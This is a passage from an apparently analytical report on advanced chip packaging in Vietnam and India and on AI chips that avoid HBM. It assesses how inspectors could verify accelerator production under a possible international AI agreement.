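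The substrate adds much more. Amkor's investor slides show packages growing from 45 millimetres a side to 85 and then more than 100. If an 85-millimetre substrate is 2 millimetres thick and twice as dense as water, it weighs about 29 grams. Adding the processor dies, the memory and a metal lid or frame brings the estimate for a large accelerator package to roughly 50 grams, about 140 times the Bac Ninh average.

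Accelerators clearly weren't the plant's main product in early 2025, but the average weight per unit doesn't rule out a small number of them. If the ordinary units weighed 0.30 grams instead of 0.35, 21 tonnes would be unexplained, enough for 420,000 accelerators.

The plant exported only $13.3 million worth of products in 2024, too little for it to have been a significant source of AI accelerators, even if it had made nothing else. Epoch AI's estimate of what a B200 costs to make leaves about $1,600 for packaging, testing and everything else, after subtracting the memory, the processor dies and the losses from failed packages. If Amkor had charged $1,600 a chip, its exports would have amounted to about 8,300 accelerators. At half that price, they would have amounted to about 17,000, while companies make millions of accelerators a year.

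Neither calculation rules out the plant packaging accelerators later. At 0.35 grams each, 3.6 billion units would weigh 1,260 tonnes, which is 340 tonnes less than the requested limit. A much simpler explanation for the difference than accelerators is that Amkor expects to make somewhat heavier phone modules and memory packages. But 340 tonnes could in principle be nearly seven million accelerators, enough to make Bac Ninh one of the largest accelerator plants in the world, and they would raise the average weight of the plant's products by only a tenth of a gram.

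Weight would work better as a check on individual shipments. A thousand phone modules should weigh about 350 grams, while a thousand accelerators would weigh about 50 kilograms. Vietnam Investment Review's *Amkor Technology to triple factory output in Vietnam* reports that the plant will export everything it makes, so every finished unit should pass through customs. Officers could spot accelerators labelled as phone parts by comparing each box's weight with the declared number of units, without opening the box. They would still need to check that the declared number was right.

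### Where Amkor plans to put its AI work

Amkor is moving system-in-package (SiP) production to its Bac Ninh plant to make room for AI work in South Korea. In February, Amkor (2026) named SiP as the plant's product. The plant had just broken even, after its start-up costs reduced Amkor's 2025 gross margin by 0.9 percentage points, or about $60 million on sales of $6.7 billion.

Amkor's equipment budget is stronger evidence of where it wants to do its AI work. The company planned to spend 30 to 35 per cent of its 2026 capital budget, or $750 million to $1.05 billion, on equipment for high-density fan-out, testing and other advanced packaging. Chief executive Kevin Engel said this equipment was for South Korea and Taiwan. He also said Amkor's operations in Korea and, to a small extent, Taiwan were helping to relieve the current packaging shortage, and didn't mention Vietnam.

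In July, Amkor (2026) said it was expanding the Vietnamese plant in phases to make more SiP modules and NAND packages. Much of the equipment is used machinery shipped from Korea, and workers in Vietnam prove to each customer that it still works properly. By then, some customers' products were in volume production at Bac Ninh and others were still being qualified. Engel expected the disruption to one group of products to last into the first half of 2027.

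The staffing plans also suggest that the plant is meant for ordinary assembly work. Amkor expects to employ 5,700 people in Bac Ninh, or one for every $280,000 of investment. At its Arizona campus, it expects to employ more than 3,500 people for about $12 billion, or roughly one for every $3.4 million. American construction costs explain some of this twelve-fold difference, but advanced packaging also needs much more machinery.

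Amkor has given no sign that it plans to package accelerators in Korea and send them to Vietnam for the final test, though in theory it could. It sells packaging and testing together to save customers time, and shipping the chips to Vietnam between the two steps would reduce that saving. Quartr's *Amkor Technology (AMKR) investor relations material*, a machine-generated summary of a conference talk late in 2026, also places the growth in test demand in Korea.

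Amkor's shortage of space is the best reason to expect accelerators in Bac Ninh eventually, but the company has already chosen other sites for its AI expansion. The same summary reports that Amkor expects demand for AI packaging to exceed the industry's capacity for another two to three years. A 23-hectare site with trained workers could become attractive if the company's other plants filled up. However, Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026) links the new Gwangju building to that demand, and Arizona will add more room from 2028.

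A new line would also take time to qualify. According to Quartr's summary, Amkor expects to finish qualifying a bridge-based package for AMD in 2027 and to increase production from late that year into 2028. A plant with no experience of such work would probably take at least as long. Bac Ninh is therefore unlikely to package accelerators in volume before 2029, and it may never do so.

Besides deliveries of HBM and new bonding machines, a new environmental permit might alert inspectors to a change, because some methods of making dense wiring use plating and etching chemicals. The 2025 filing already includes plating lines, but these alone are weak evidence of an AI project because plants also use plating for many ordinary packages.

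### Intel and Hana Micron

Intel's assembly and test plant in Ho Chi Minh City, which opened in 2010, is a more plausible future source of accelerators than Amkor's, though it has mainly packaged ordinary computer processors. In July 2025 Intel said it would move its Costa Rican assembly and test work to its larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia, which would add more work of the same kind.

TrendForce reported in May 2026 that Vietnam was a growth site for EMIB. This is more important, because an assembly plant can build EMIB accelerators if its machines are accurate enough. But Intel also uses EMIB in its own server processors, and it has not publicly assigned any customer's AI chip to Vietnam. The equipment was due in the second half of 2026, so volume production would probably not start before 2027.

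Hana Micron, a South Korean contract packager that mainly handles memory chips, has plants in the part of Bac Ninh province that was Bac Giang until a 2025 merger. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the company was investing about $930 million through 2026 to expand its packaging of older kinds of memory in Vietnam. These chips go into a wide range of electronics, and packaging them doesn't require joining memory to a processor. Occasional inspections would be enough, as at Amkor's plant.

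### Vietnam's position between Washington and Beijing

All three companies are based in the United States or South Korea, so their home governments would probably support an AI agreement that covered them. Vietnam would still have to let inspectors in.

The US Commerce Department has long placed Vietnam in Country Group D:1, a list of countries that raise national security concerns and that also includes China. The department used this list when it extended its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2023, so exporters needed a licence to send the chips to Vietnam. It said it would normally approve such licences unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

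Vietnam has repeatedly asked the United States to take it off the export-control list. Removal would make it easier for companies to bring controlled technology into Vietnam, but it would also reduce US influence. A plant that packages accelerators has to import advanced processor dies, so the United States can use licensing to demand records or inspections before the plant starts work.

In October 2025 Vietnam issued Decree 259 on strategic trade, which requires licences to export listed goods with both civilian and military uses and gives the trade ministry the main role in enforcement. Like Malaysia's permit for AI chips, the decree mainly covers goods that leave or pass through the country, so a treaty would have to add a duty to report incoming dies and HBM. There is little public record so far of the decree's enforcement in the chip industry.

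Vietnam has more experience of American pressure over goods from China. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 40 per cent tariff on goods that other countries shipped through Vietnam to avoid higher duties. Vietnam had already ordered stricter checks for false labels of origin that spring. Those checks mostly concern ordinary trade, but the work resembles tracing a chain of custody, because officials must establish where a product's parts came from and what the Vietnamese factory did to them.

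Vietnam's government would be reluctant to join an arrangement that looked like an American campaign against China. The United States is Vietnam's largest export market, while China is its neighbour and its largest source of imports, including many of the parts its electronics factories assemble. In September 2023 Vietnam raised the United States to its highest diplomatic rank, which China already held. Three months later it received Xi Jinping in Hanoi and signed many agreements with China.

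Vietnam would probably be more comfortable with inspectors from an international body. It has had an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in force since 2012, which gives nuclear inspectors access to more places and information than a basic safeguards agreement does. Chip plants raise different commercial concerns, but the protocol shows that Vietnam doesn't object to intrusive inspection in principle. If both Washington and Beijing joined an AI agreement, Vietnam would have little reason to refuse, particularly while its plants make few or no accelerators and inspections would burden them little.

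## Micron's plant and other packaging projects in India

India started later than Malaysia and Vietnam. Micron, the American memory maker, opened the country's first large packaging plant in February 2026, and two Indian companies had plants in production by July. These plants handle memory, power modules and other ordinary chips, and none is known to join processors to HBM. The American company 3D Glass Solutions (3DGS) is building a plant aimed at advanced packaging in the eastern state of Odisha, but it will mainly make a component for other companies' packages.

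### Micron at Sanand

Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened Micron's plant at Sanand, in the western state of Gujarat, on 28 February. The plant takes finished wafers of NAND flash and of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, from Micron's fabs in other countries and turns them into packaged chips and memory modules. Its first shipment contained modules for laptops that Dell makes in India, according to I-Connect007's *Micron Celebrates Opening of India's First Semiconductor Assembly and Test Facility* (2026), a copy of Micron's press release.

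Micron puts the combined investment by the company and its government partners at about $2.75 billion. PMIndia's *PM to visit Gujarat on 28th February* (2026), a notice on the prime minister's website, gives a total of more than 225 billion rupees. Both figures are probably the original budget, because they imply about 82 rupees to the dollar, the exchange rate in mid-2023, when Micron announced the project. Micron may have spent more or less by the opening. In 2023 Micron said it would pay up to $825 million, or 30 per cent, while the central government would pay 50 per cent and Gujarat 20 per cent. That budget also included a second phase, which Micron planned for later in the decade.

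When its Sanand plant opened, Micron expected to assemble and test tens of millions of chips there in 2026 and hundreds of millions in 2027. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, repeated both targets in September and said the plant's capacity already exceeded the memory needs of India's entire laptop market (Kumar (2026), in *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand*). Indians buy very roughly 10 million laptops a year. If each needs 8 to 16 memory chips, the plant could already assemble around 80 to 160 million chips a year, so the 2027 target is believable. In August the state government allowed the plant to run 12-hour shifts within a 48-hour week. Kshatriya (2026), in *Gujarat approves Micron's Sanand plant to operate 12-hour shifts*, describes this as the first such approval in Gujarat.

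Micron built the plant fairly quickly. It broke ground in September 2023, began installing machines in a pilot facility five months later and started commercial production in February 2026, according to PMIndia's *The inauguration of Micron's semiconductor facility marks a milestone* (2026). The 29 months from groundbreaking to commercial production are a useful benchmark for India's other projects, most of which have less experienced owners.

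### Whether Micron will make HBM in India

Shortly before the opening, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said Micron would also work on HBM, according to India Shipping News' *Micron to start production at Gujarat ATMP facility by Feb-end* (2026). If he meant that Micron would stack HBM at Sanand, India would already be part of the AI chip supply chain.

In its March release, however, Micron called its expansion in India "conventional assembly and test" and said it would complement the advanced packaging it plans in the United States. Micron is the better authority, since it decides what machines to install. The Indian government's own notices about the plant also list only DRAM and NAND. Krishnan may have been describing Micron's business in general, or its engineers in Hyderabad and Bengaluru, who could work on HBM without Micron making any in India. HBM is also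 a kind of DRAM, so it would be easy to confuse the two.

Modi said the plant's products would supply data centres and AI applications, but those use ordinary DRAM and flash drives too.

Micron's main site for stacking HBM is Taichung, in Taiwan, where it opened a plant in 2023 that combines wafer testing with advanced packaging. Its second will be in Singapore, where it broke ground in January 2025 on an HBM packaging plant that it expects to cost about $7 billion. It planned to start operations there in 2026 and to get a meaningful share of its HBM from the plant in 2027. A year after starting this plant, Micron began building a separate $24 billion fab in Singapore, which will make NAND wafers from 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Micron opens $2.75bn chip assembly plant in India*.

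Micron said in 2025 that it would also bring HBM packaging to the United States. Chen (2026) reports in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* that the company has since raised its planned American investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 and wants to make 40 per cent of its DRAM there. Stacking DRAM in the United States makes more sense as Micron produces more of the wafers there. India would therefore compete for this work with Taiwan, Singapore and the United States, which are all ahead of it.

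Singapore is the more urgent case for a treaty. Inspectors comparing the memory makers' shipments with the packagers' deliveries would need Singapore's records from 2027 at the latest. Singapore is also close to Penang, where Intel could use the memory stacks in EMIB packages.

If Micron brought stacking to Sanand, the volumes could be large. For example, stacking 100 million memory dies a year, 12 to a stack, would make about 8.3 million stacks before failures, enough for roughly a million accelerators with eight stacks each. The stacks would still have to go to an accelerator packaging plant, so counting them at Sanand could help check a count of accelerators but not replace it.

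Stacking HBM at Micron's Sanand plant would also remove a warning sign, because a hidden packaging line in India could then get HBM without importing it. Inspectors would have to account for every stack leaving the plant, including the rejects. Inspectors would probably have a year or more of notice, because Micron would first have to install machines for thinning and stacking the dies and show that they worked.

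### Tata, CG Semi and Kaynes

By July 2026 the Indian government had approved 12 chip projects, nine of them packaging plants. Prokerala's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026) lists the markets they are meant to serve, which include household appliances, cars, industrial electronics, telecommunications and aerospace, but not AI data centres. The table shows the five main packaging projects, with costs in billions of rupees.

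| Project | Owner | Product | Cost | Planned output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanand, Gujarat | Micron | DRAM and NAND | 225 | Hundreds of millions of chips in 2027 | In production |
| Jagiroad, Assam | Tata Electronics | Chips for cars, phones and other electronics | 270 | 48 million chips a day | Pilot production in October |
| Sanand, Gujarat | CG Semi | Chips for cars, industry and consumer goods | 76 | About 15 million chips a day | In production |
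| Sanand, Gujarat | Kaynes Semicon | Power modules and other ordinary chips | 33 | About 6 million chips a day | In production |
| Bhubaneswar, Odisha | 3DGS | Glass substrates and modules | 19 | 70,000 glass panels a year | Under construction |

Tata's plant in Assam is the largest. In June the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, said that Tata would export about 48 million chips a day from November (IANS's *Assam to Export 48 Million Chips Daily from November* (2026)). But in early October he said that Tata had finished the first cleanroom and was making pilot chips, and that Modi would probably open the plant in December or January (The Sentinel's *PM Modi Likely to Inaugurate Jagiroad Semiconductor Plant in December* (2026)). A plant can't plausibly go from pilot chips to 48 million a day in a month, and the figure matches the capacity the government approved in 2024, so Sarma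 was probably giving the plant's eventual output.

Tata's planned output of 48 million chips a day is good evidence that the chips are ordinary. TSMC can process about 1.23 million CoWoS wafers in 2026. If each wafer yields about 15 large packages, that is about 18 million accelerators a year, fewer than half the chips Tata wants to package in a day. Tata plans to use wire bonding, flip-chip and a form of system-in-package. Its new partner for the plant, Japan's Enomoto, makes precision components and will contribute research and technical know-how (Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, Enomoto sign MoU to boost chip packaging in India* (2026)).

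In December 2025, Tata and Intel agreed to explore packaging Intel products for the Indian market at Tata's plants and collaborating on advanced packaging in India. The agreement is the most likely way for Tata to learn Intel's EMIB packaging technology. But Intel still has capacity to fill at its own complex in Penang, so it has little reason to hurry.

CG Semi opened its plant on 4 July 2026. The Indian engineering company CG Power owns 92.3 per cent of it, and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas and the Thai packager Stars Microelectronics, which supply technology, own the rest. Prokerala's *India to produce 1.5 crore chips daily at Sanand* (2026) reports that the plant will start at 200 million chips a year and grow to 500 crore, or 5 billion. *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026) gives the same starting figure but a target of 500 million. The larger target must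 be right, because Modi also spoke of 15 million chips a day, or about 5.5 billion a year. The plant is therefore starting at about 4 per cent of its planned output.

Kaynes Semicon, part of an Indian electronics manufacturer, opened its Sanand plant in the spring. Its first products include power modules for the American company Alpha and Omega Semiconductor. These modules control the current in motors and appliances. They can hold several dies, but the dies switch power and do not compute.

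Some of the smaller projects are more modest than their names suggest. In August 2025 the government approved a plant in Andhra Pradesh by Advanced System in Package Technologies, along with the 3DGS project (PMIndia's *Cabinet approves semiconductor manufacturing units in Odisha, Punjab and Andhra Pradesh*). The Andhra Pradesh plant will package chips for phones, set-top boxes and cars with technology from a South Korean partner. In 2026 the government approved another modest packaging plant, in Gujarat, alongside a factory for tiny display lights (PMIndia's *Cabinet approves two more semiconductor manufacturing units*). The Gujarat plant and the display-light factory will together cost about 39 billion rupees, or a seventh of the cost of Tata's plant.

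### Glass substrates in Odisha

Today's large packages sit on substrates with a core of resin and glass fibre. A solid glass core stays flatter and can carry finer wiring. Its flatness could help with the warping that makes Intel's largest EMIB packages difficult to build. To make a glass core, a plant drills or etches tiny holes through a glass sheet, fills them with copper to carry power and signals, and builds layers of wiring on both sides.

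3DGS is building its plant at Bhubaneswar, the capital of Odisha, through a wholly owned Indian subsidiary. The venture arms of Intel, Lockheed Martin and the equipment maker Applied Materials have invested in 3DGS. The plant's planned annual output is 70,000 glass panels, 50 million assembled units and about 13,000 modules that combine several dies in three dimensions, according to The Week's *Majhi Vaishnaw unveil India's first advanced 3D chip packaging unit in Bhubaneswar* (2026).

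The modules are the closest thing in India to accelerator packaging, but the plant will make only 13,000 a year. Even if every module were an accelerator, that would equal about 70 CoWoS wafers a month, compared with well over 100,000 at TSMC. Many will probably not be accelerators, since the plant will also serve makers of radar, defence electronics and 5G equipment.

The glass panels could matter more. 3DGS hasn't published their size, but a common industry size is about 510 by 515 millimetres, which fits 16 substrates of 120 millimetres a side. At that size, 70,000 panels a year would yield up to 1.1 million substrates for very large packages. The plant could therefore supply parts for many accelerators while packaging almost none itself.

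Inspectors could use the plant's records to check its customers' output, but only if the customers bought substrates already cut to size or the inspectors knew how many substrates each panel yielded. Glass substrates should be a better guide to the number of accelerators than ordinary substrates. They will cost more at first, so chip designers will probably keep them for the biggest packages, which are more likely to be accelerators.

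3DGS held its groundbreaking ceremony on 19 April 2026. Odisha's main opposition party, the BJD, dismissed the event as a "photo shoot exercise". Better evidence that the project is real came in November, when the German equipment maker SCHMID announced an order for machines that treat glass panels with liquid chemicals. Evertiq's *SCHMID wins equipment order for glass core substrate plant in South Asia* (2026) reports that SCHMID named neither the customer nor the country. The customer is almost certainly 3DGS, because the order came from an American company that specialises in glass packaging and is for a plant designed to make around 70,000 panels a year.

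3DGS aims to start commercial production by August 2028 and reach full volume by August 2030 (Indian Infrastructure, *India lays foundation for first advanced 3D chip packaging unit in Odisha*). Production would then start 28 months after groundbreaking, about as long as Micron took at Sanand. 3DGS will probably be late, because it is moving from pilot production to industrial scale for the first time, whereas Micron was installing a process it already ran elsewhere. 3DGS also faces competitors in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China that are aiming for orders in 2027 and 2028 (Han 2026, *Glass substrates, TGV set to reshape 2027 advanced packaging race*).

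On 29 May 2026 Odisha's government announced that Intel and 3DGS had signed a memorandum to "explore" a second, much larger glass-substrate factory in the state. The Next Web's *Intel and 3DGS back a $3.3bn glass-substrate plant in India's Odisha* puts the cost at $3.3 billion over five to six years, but mistakenly gives the smaller plant's planned output and subsidy as the larger one's. The two can't be the same project, because $3.3 billion is roughly 15 times the smaller plant's budget.

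The larger factory may never be built. Government of Odisha's *Odisha Government announces that Intel and 3D Glass Solutions are Exploring Opportunity* (2026) makes it conditional on official approvals and on money from the state and central governments. Business Today's *From missed fabs to glass substrates* (2026) notes that the factory would not make chips. But it would make Intel more dependent on India for parts, which would give inspectors another place to check how many large packages Intel was making.

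### How the subsidies work

Under its first chip programme, India's central government pays half of a packaging plant's capital expenditure, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves modifications in programme for development of semiconductors*. It pays "pari passu" (in step), releasing a matching share as the company spends its own money on buildings and machines. The payments stop if the company stops building, so the government is less likely to pay for a plant that is never finished.

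State governments add to the central subsidy. For the 3DGS plant, the central government has approved 7.99 billion rupees and Odisha about 4 billion. If the central payment is exactly half of the eligible spending, that spending is about 16 billion rupees and the two governments are covering 75 per cent of it. The whole project costs 19.4 billion, so 3DGS must pay about 7.4 billion, or 38 per cent, compared with Micron's 30 per cent at Sanand.

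These generous terms help explain why companies build in a country with few local suppliers. But they lower only the cost of the plant, not of the processor dies and HBM that a newcomer to accelerator packaging would ruin while learning. To attract a line like TSMC's, India would have to offer a different kind of support or find a customer willing to bear those losses.

The cabinet approved a successor programme, Semicon 2.0, on 15 July 2026, with a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees (about $14 billion), two-thirds more than the first programme's 760 billion. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* describes six "pillars", including factories, chip design, equipment, materials and research. The fourth pillar is packaging, through which the government wants to bring some of the most advanced techniques to India (Indian Infrastructure's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with a Rs 1.275 trillion budget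 outlay* (2026)). This is a change from the first programme, which treated conventional and advanced packaging alike.

Under Semicon 2.0, the government will again pay out its support as the company spends its own money, over a project period of up to six years, according to the scheme's official page, India Semiconductor Mission's *Semicon 2.0*. The 3DGS timetable suggests how long an advanced plant might take. 3DGS expects to start production three years after government approval and reach full volume two years later. On that schedule, an accelerator packaging plant approved in early 2027 would begin production in early 2030 and reach full volume in 2032.

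The subsidy payments would also give India a simple way to prepare for an AI agreement. Officials already have to check a company's purchases before they release its money. They could also require subsidised plants to report incoming HBM and large processor dies, though this would be easier to write into new contracts than to add to existing ones. Once the government had made its last payment, it would need a law to enforce the reporting requirement.

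### India's record on inspections

India has moved closer to the United States on chip supply. At the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, it signed the Pax Silica agreement, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Modi presented it mainly as a way to make the supply of critical minerals more reliable. India also belongs to the Quad, a group with the United States, Japan and Australia that has had a semiconductor supply chain initiative since 2021. Neither arrangement gives other members a right to inspect Indian plants.

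The United States also trusts India with sensitive technology more than it trusts Vietnam. India is not in Country Group D:1, so the 2023 licence requirement for AI chips that covered Vietnam did not apply to India. This makes it easier to build an accelerator plant in India but gives Washington less leverage over inspections there.

India controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses through a list called SCOMET. In 2017 it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate such lists, and it has largely aligned SCOMET with the group's list. The American restrictions on AI chips are not part of the Wassenaar list, so India doesn't automatically control the chips that the United States does.

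In 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 Dell servers designed for AI to Russia for about $300 million, and that many had reached India from Malaysia. The United States sanctioned Shreya and several other Indian companies that October. India's foreign ministry replied that, as it understood the matter, the companies had not broken Indian law. India would probably enforce controls it had agreed to in a treaty, but it has been unwilling to treat American rules as its own.

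Nuclear inspections are the best precedent for what India might accept. India has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. But India agreed to IAEA inspections at the reactors it chose to declare civilian, which were 14 of the 22 it then had or was building, and kept the rest closed to inspectors. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, is much narrower than Vietnam's and doesn't give inspectors the usual right to visit further sites.

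India has accepted more intrusive inspections when the same rules applied to every country. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention as a founding member, declared a stockpile it had denied having, and destroyed it by 2009 under international supervision. Inspectors still visit its commercial chemical plants. These plants are a closer comparison for chip packaging than reactors are, because they belong to private companies with trade secrets to protect.

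On this record, India would probably admit inspectors to a list of named packaging plants if the United States and China accepted the same rules. It would be much less likely to let inspectors visit any building they suspected of hiding an accelerator line. American ownership would help with Micron and 3DGS, but Tata, CG Semi and Kaynes are Indian-controlled, so New Delhi's consent would matter most for them. India might also ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of AI chips, since it accepted the nuclear inspections as part of a bargain that reopened its access to foreign reactors and fuel in 2008.

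## AI chips that need no advanced packaging

Many of the checks described so far rely on tracking HBM to the plants that use it. But some AI chips have neither HBM nor an interposer, so a company can assemble them without an advanced packaging line like TSMC's. Inspectors would face this problem even if every accelerator packaging plant stayed in Taiwan.

Nvidia designed one such chip, Rubin CPX, around the memory used in graphics cards. Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia has licensed, keeps data in memory on the processor die. Cerebras, another American company, does the same on a processor the size of a dinner plate. Nvidia seems to have abandoned the original Rubin CPX design, but the Groq and Cerebras chips are in production.

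### What fast memory is for

A language model answers a prompt in two steps. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip must move all of the model's weights, the numbers set in training, from memory to the processor, according to Cerebras's May 2026 share prospectus. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 reads its HBM at about 8 terabytes a second, so it can read all of those weights at most 57 times a second. With graphics memory at 2 terabytes a second, the limit would be 14 times a second.

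Operators ease this limit by serving many users at once, since reading the weights once can produce a token for each user. Prefill has the same advantage even with a single user, because the chip applies each weight to every token in the prompt. Prefill speed therefore depends more on the processor than on the memory.

HBM is fast mainly because it has so many connections. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, while a chip of GDDR7, the current graphics memory, has 32. HBM therefore needs an interposer or silicon bridges, while GDDR7's few connections can run across an ordinary circuit board.

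### Graphics memory in Nvidia's Rubin CPX

Nvidia announced Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a prefill chip that would work beside its main Rubin GPUs. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes a single processor die in a conventional flip-chip package that would read 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory at about 2 terabytes a second. The HBM4 planned for the main Rubin GPU was ten times as fast, but GDDR7 cost less than half as much per gigabyte. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of day this year* notes that the memory would sit on the circuit board. A packaging plant would therefore have handled only the processor, and many flip-chip plants could probably have done the work.

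The chip suited prefill because its planned computing speed was high relative to its memory speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026), it would have done up to 30 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, or 15,000 in the time it took to read one byte from memory. At that precision, a weight takes up about half a byte, and applying it to one token takes two operations. To run at full speed, the chip would have had to apply each weight to about 3,750 tokens at once. A long document contains enough tokens for this, but while writing an answer for one user, the chip would have spent nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

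By March 2026 Rubin CPX had disappeared from Nvidia's roadmap. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* reports that Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said the company had only postponed the idea and might return to it in 2028. Later accounts conflict. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported around the start of September that Nvidia had revived the chip for production in early 2027. In November, *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026), on the small Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, said that Nvidia had confirmed the cancellation.

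The disagreement matters little for packaging, because Kuo's revived chip has 168 gigabytes of HBM4 instead of GDDR7 and would need accelerator packaging. If Kuo is right, Nvidia chose HBM for a prefill chip despite a severe shortage, which suggests that graphics memory had serious drawbacks even for this work. But Kuo also says that prefill makes up more than half of all inference (running trained models), so another designer could still find a large market for a cheap chip built to the 2025 plan.

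Nvidia already sells data-centre cards that use graphics memory. Its RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 and uses the same processor design as the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Inspectors at a packaging plant couldn't tell which of these processors would end up in a data centre.

### Memory on the processor in Groq's chips

Groq's chips use SRAM, memory made of transistors on the processor die. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Nvidia says the current chip, Groq 3, has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 at 22 terabytes a second, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform*. The Groq chip reads its memory about seven times as fast but holds less than 1/500 as much data.

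An operator therefore needs many Groq chips. Nvidia sells them in racks of 256, and a full rack holds 128 gigabytes, too little for the 140-gigabyte model in Cerebras's example.

Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire many of its staff. In August 2026 it announced that racks of Groq chips, which work alongside its Rubin GPUs, were in full production. Nvidia reported that one rack system generated 3,400 tokens a second with a fairly small model, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. According to a company description quoted on SemiWiki, the GPUs handle prefill (processing the prompt) and attention, the part of the calculation that refers back to earlier text. The Groq chips handle much of the rest of decode (generating the output).

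Groq 3 needs no dense connections to outside memory, so flip-chip packaging should be enough. Nvidia's descriptions of the chip omit where it is packaged. Samsung makes the dies, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, and could package them at its plants in South Korea. Inspectors stationed at TSMC might never see a Groq chip.

### Cerebras's wafer-sized processor

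Cerebras gets more SRAM onto one chip by leaving the wafer in one piece. TSMC prints the dies as usual but adds wiring across the gaps between them, and the finished chip sends work around any faulty parts. The resulting chip, the WSE-3, is about 21.5 centimetres on each side and has 58 times the area of one B200 die. It holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which it can read at 21,000 terabytes a second.

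A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has about 450 times as much memory as one Cerebras system, but the Cerebras system has 36 times the bandwidth (Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 the two companies announced a joint design in which Nvidia's GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras's CS-3 systems, each built around one WSE-3, generate the answer. In August, Cerebras had unveiled the CS-3's successor, the CS-4, which contains three faster wafer-sized processors (Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*).

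The WSE-3 needs no interposer, but its packaging is unconventional. Silicon expands less than a circuit board when both heat up, and on a chip this wide the difference could crack it. Cerebras had to develop its own materials and methods to prevent this, so an ordinary assembly plant in Penang or Gujarat couldn't readily take over the work. It is unclear where Cerebras does this packaging now. Inspectors could instead count the processors at TSMC's fab, where each one is a whole uncut wafer and easy to distinguish from a wafer of phone chips.

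### Why large-scale training still favours HBM

Training takes more memory than inference. One common training method stores about 16 bytes for each weight: the weight itself, the next correction to it, and several running records of earlier corrections. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.12 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. The table shows how many chips it would take to hold that much.

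| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Packaging | Chips needed to hold 1.12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB of HBM4 | 22 | Accelerator packaging | 4 |
| Rubin CPX, 2025 design | 128 GB of GDDR7 | 2 | Flip-chip | 9 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150 | Probably flip-chip | 2,240 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 21,000 | Cerebras's own method | 26 |

Groq's chips are a poor choice for training large models. Cerebras gets around the limited memory on its wafer by keeping the weights in separate memory and streaming them through the wafer. It has trained large models this way, though most of its recent growth comes from inference.

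Graphics memory is a less clear case. Nine chips are not many, and much of training resembles prefill because it applies each weight to a huge number of tokens at once. But some steps, such as updating the stored records, do little calculation per byte, so the memory's speed would limit them. Chips in a training cluster must also exchange results constantly, and designers tend to save their fastest links for chips with HBM. Even Kuo's revived CPX would have less than half the link bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. A company that could buy either would normally train on HBM, but one that wanted to evade an agreement might accept slower and more expensive training on graphics memory.

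An agreement couldn't safely ignore inference chips either. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing those answers is the part of inference called decode, which Groq and Cerebras chips do very quickly.

### How much AI computing power avoids HBM

There is no good published estimate of the share of AI computing power sold without HBM or an interposer, but Cerebras's sales indicate the scale. TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $510 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used at least 520,000 CoWoS wafers for the chips they shipped that year. If each wafer yields about 15 packages and each package costs $6,400 to produce, as a B200 does, those chips cost around $50 billion to make. Cerebras's revenue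 was about 1 per cent of that, and a smaller share of what customers paid for the chips, since Nvidia sells its chips for much more than they cost to make.

The share is probably growing. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems over several years, in a deal worth more than $20 billion. Two CS-3s use up to 55 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts would power about 27,000 of them. Those would have about the same silicon area as 790,000 B200s. By that measure, the whole order equals around 4 per cent of the large accelerators that TSMC's CoWoS lines could package in 2026 alone. Silicon area is a crude measure of computing power, because much of Cerebras's wafer is memory.

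Chips that need no advanced packaging probably make up no more than a few per cent of current AI chip production, excluding cards with graphics memory. Including those cards would raise the share by an unknown amount, because gamers, designers and AI companies all buy similar products. Nvidia's Groq chips could soon outnumber every other accelerator without HBM, but Nvidia hasn't said how many it is making.

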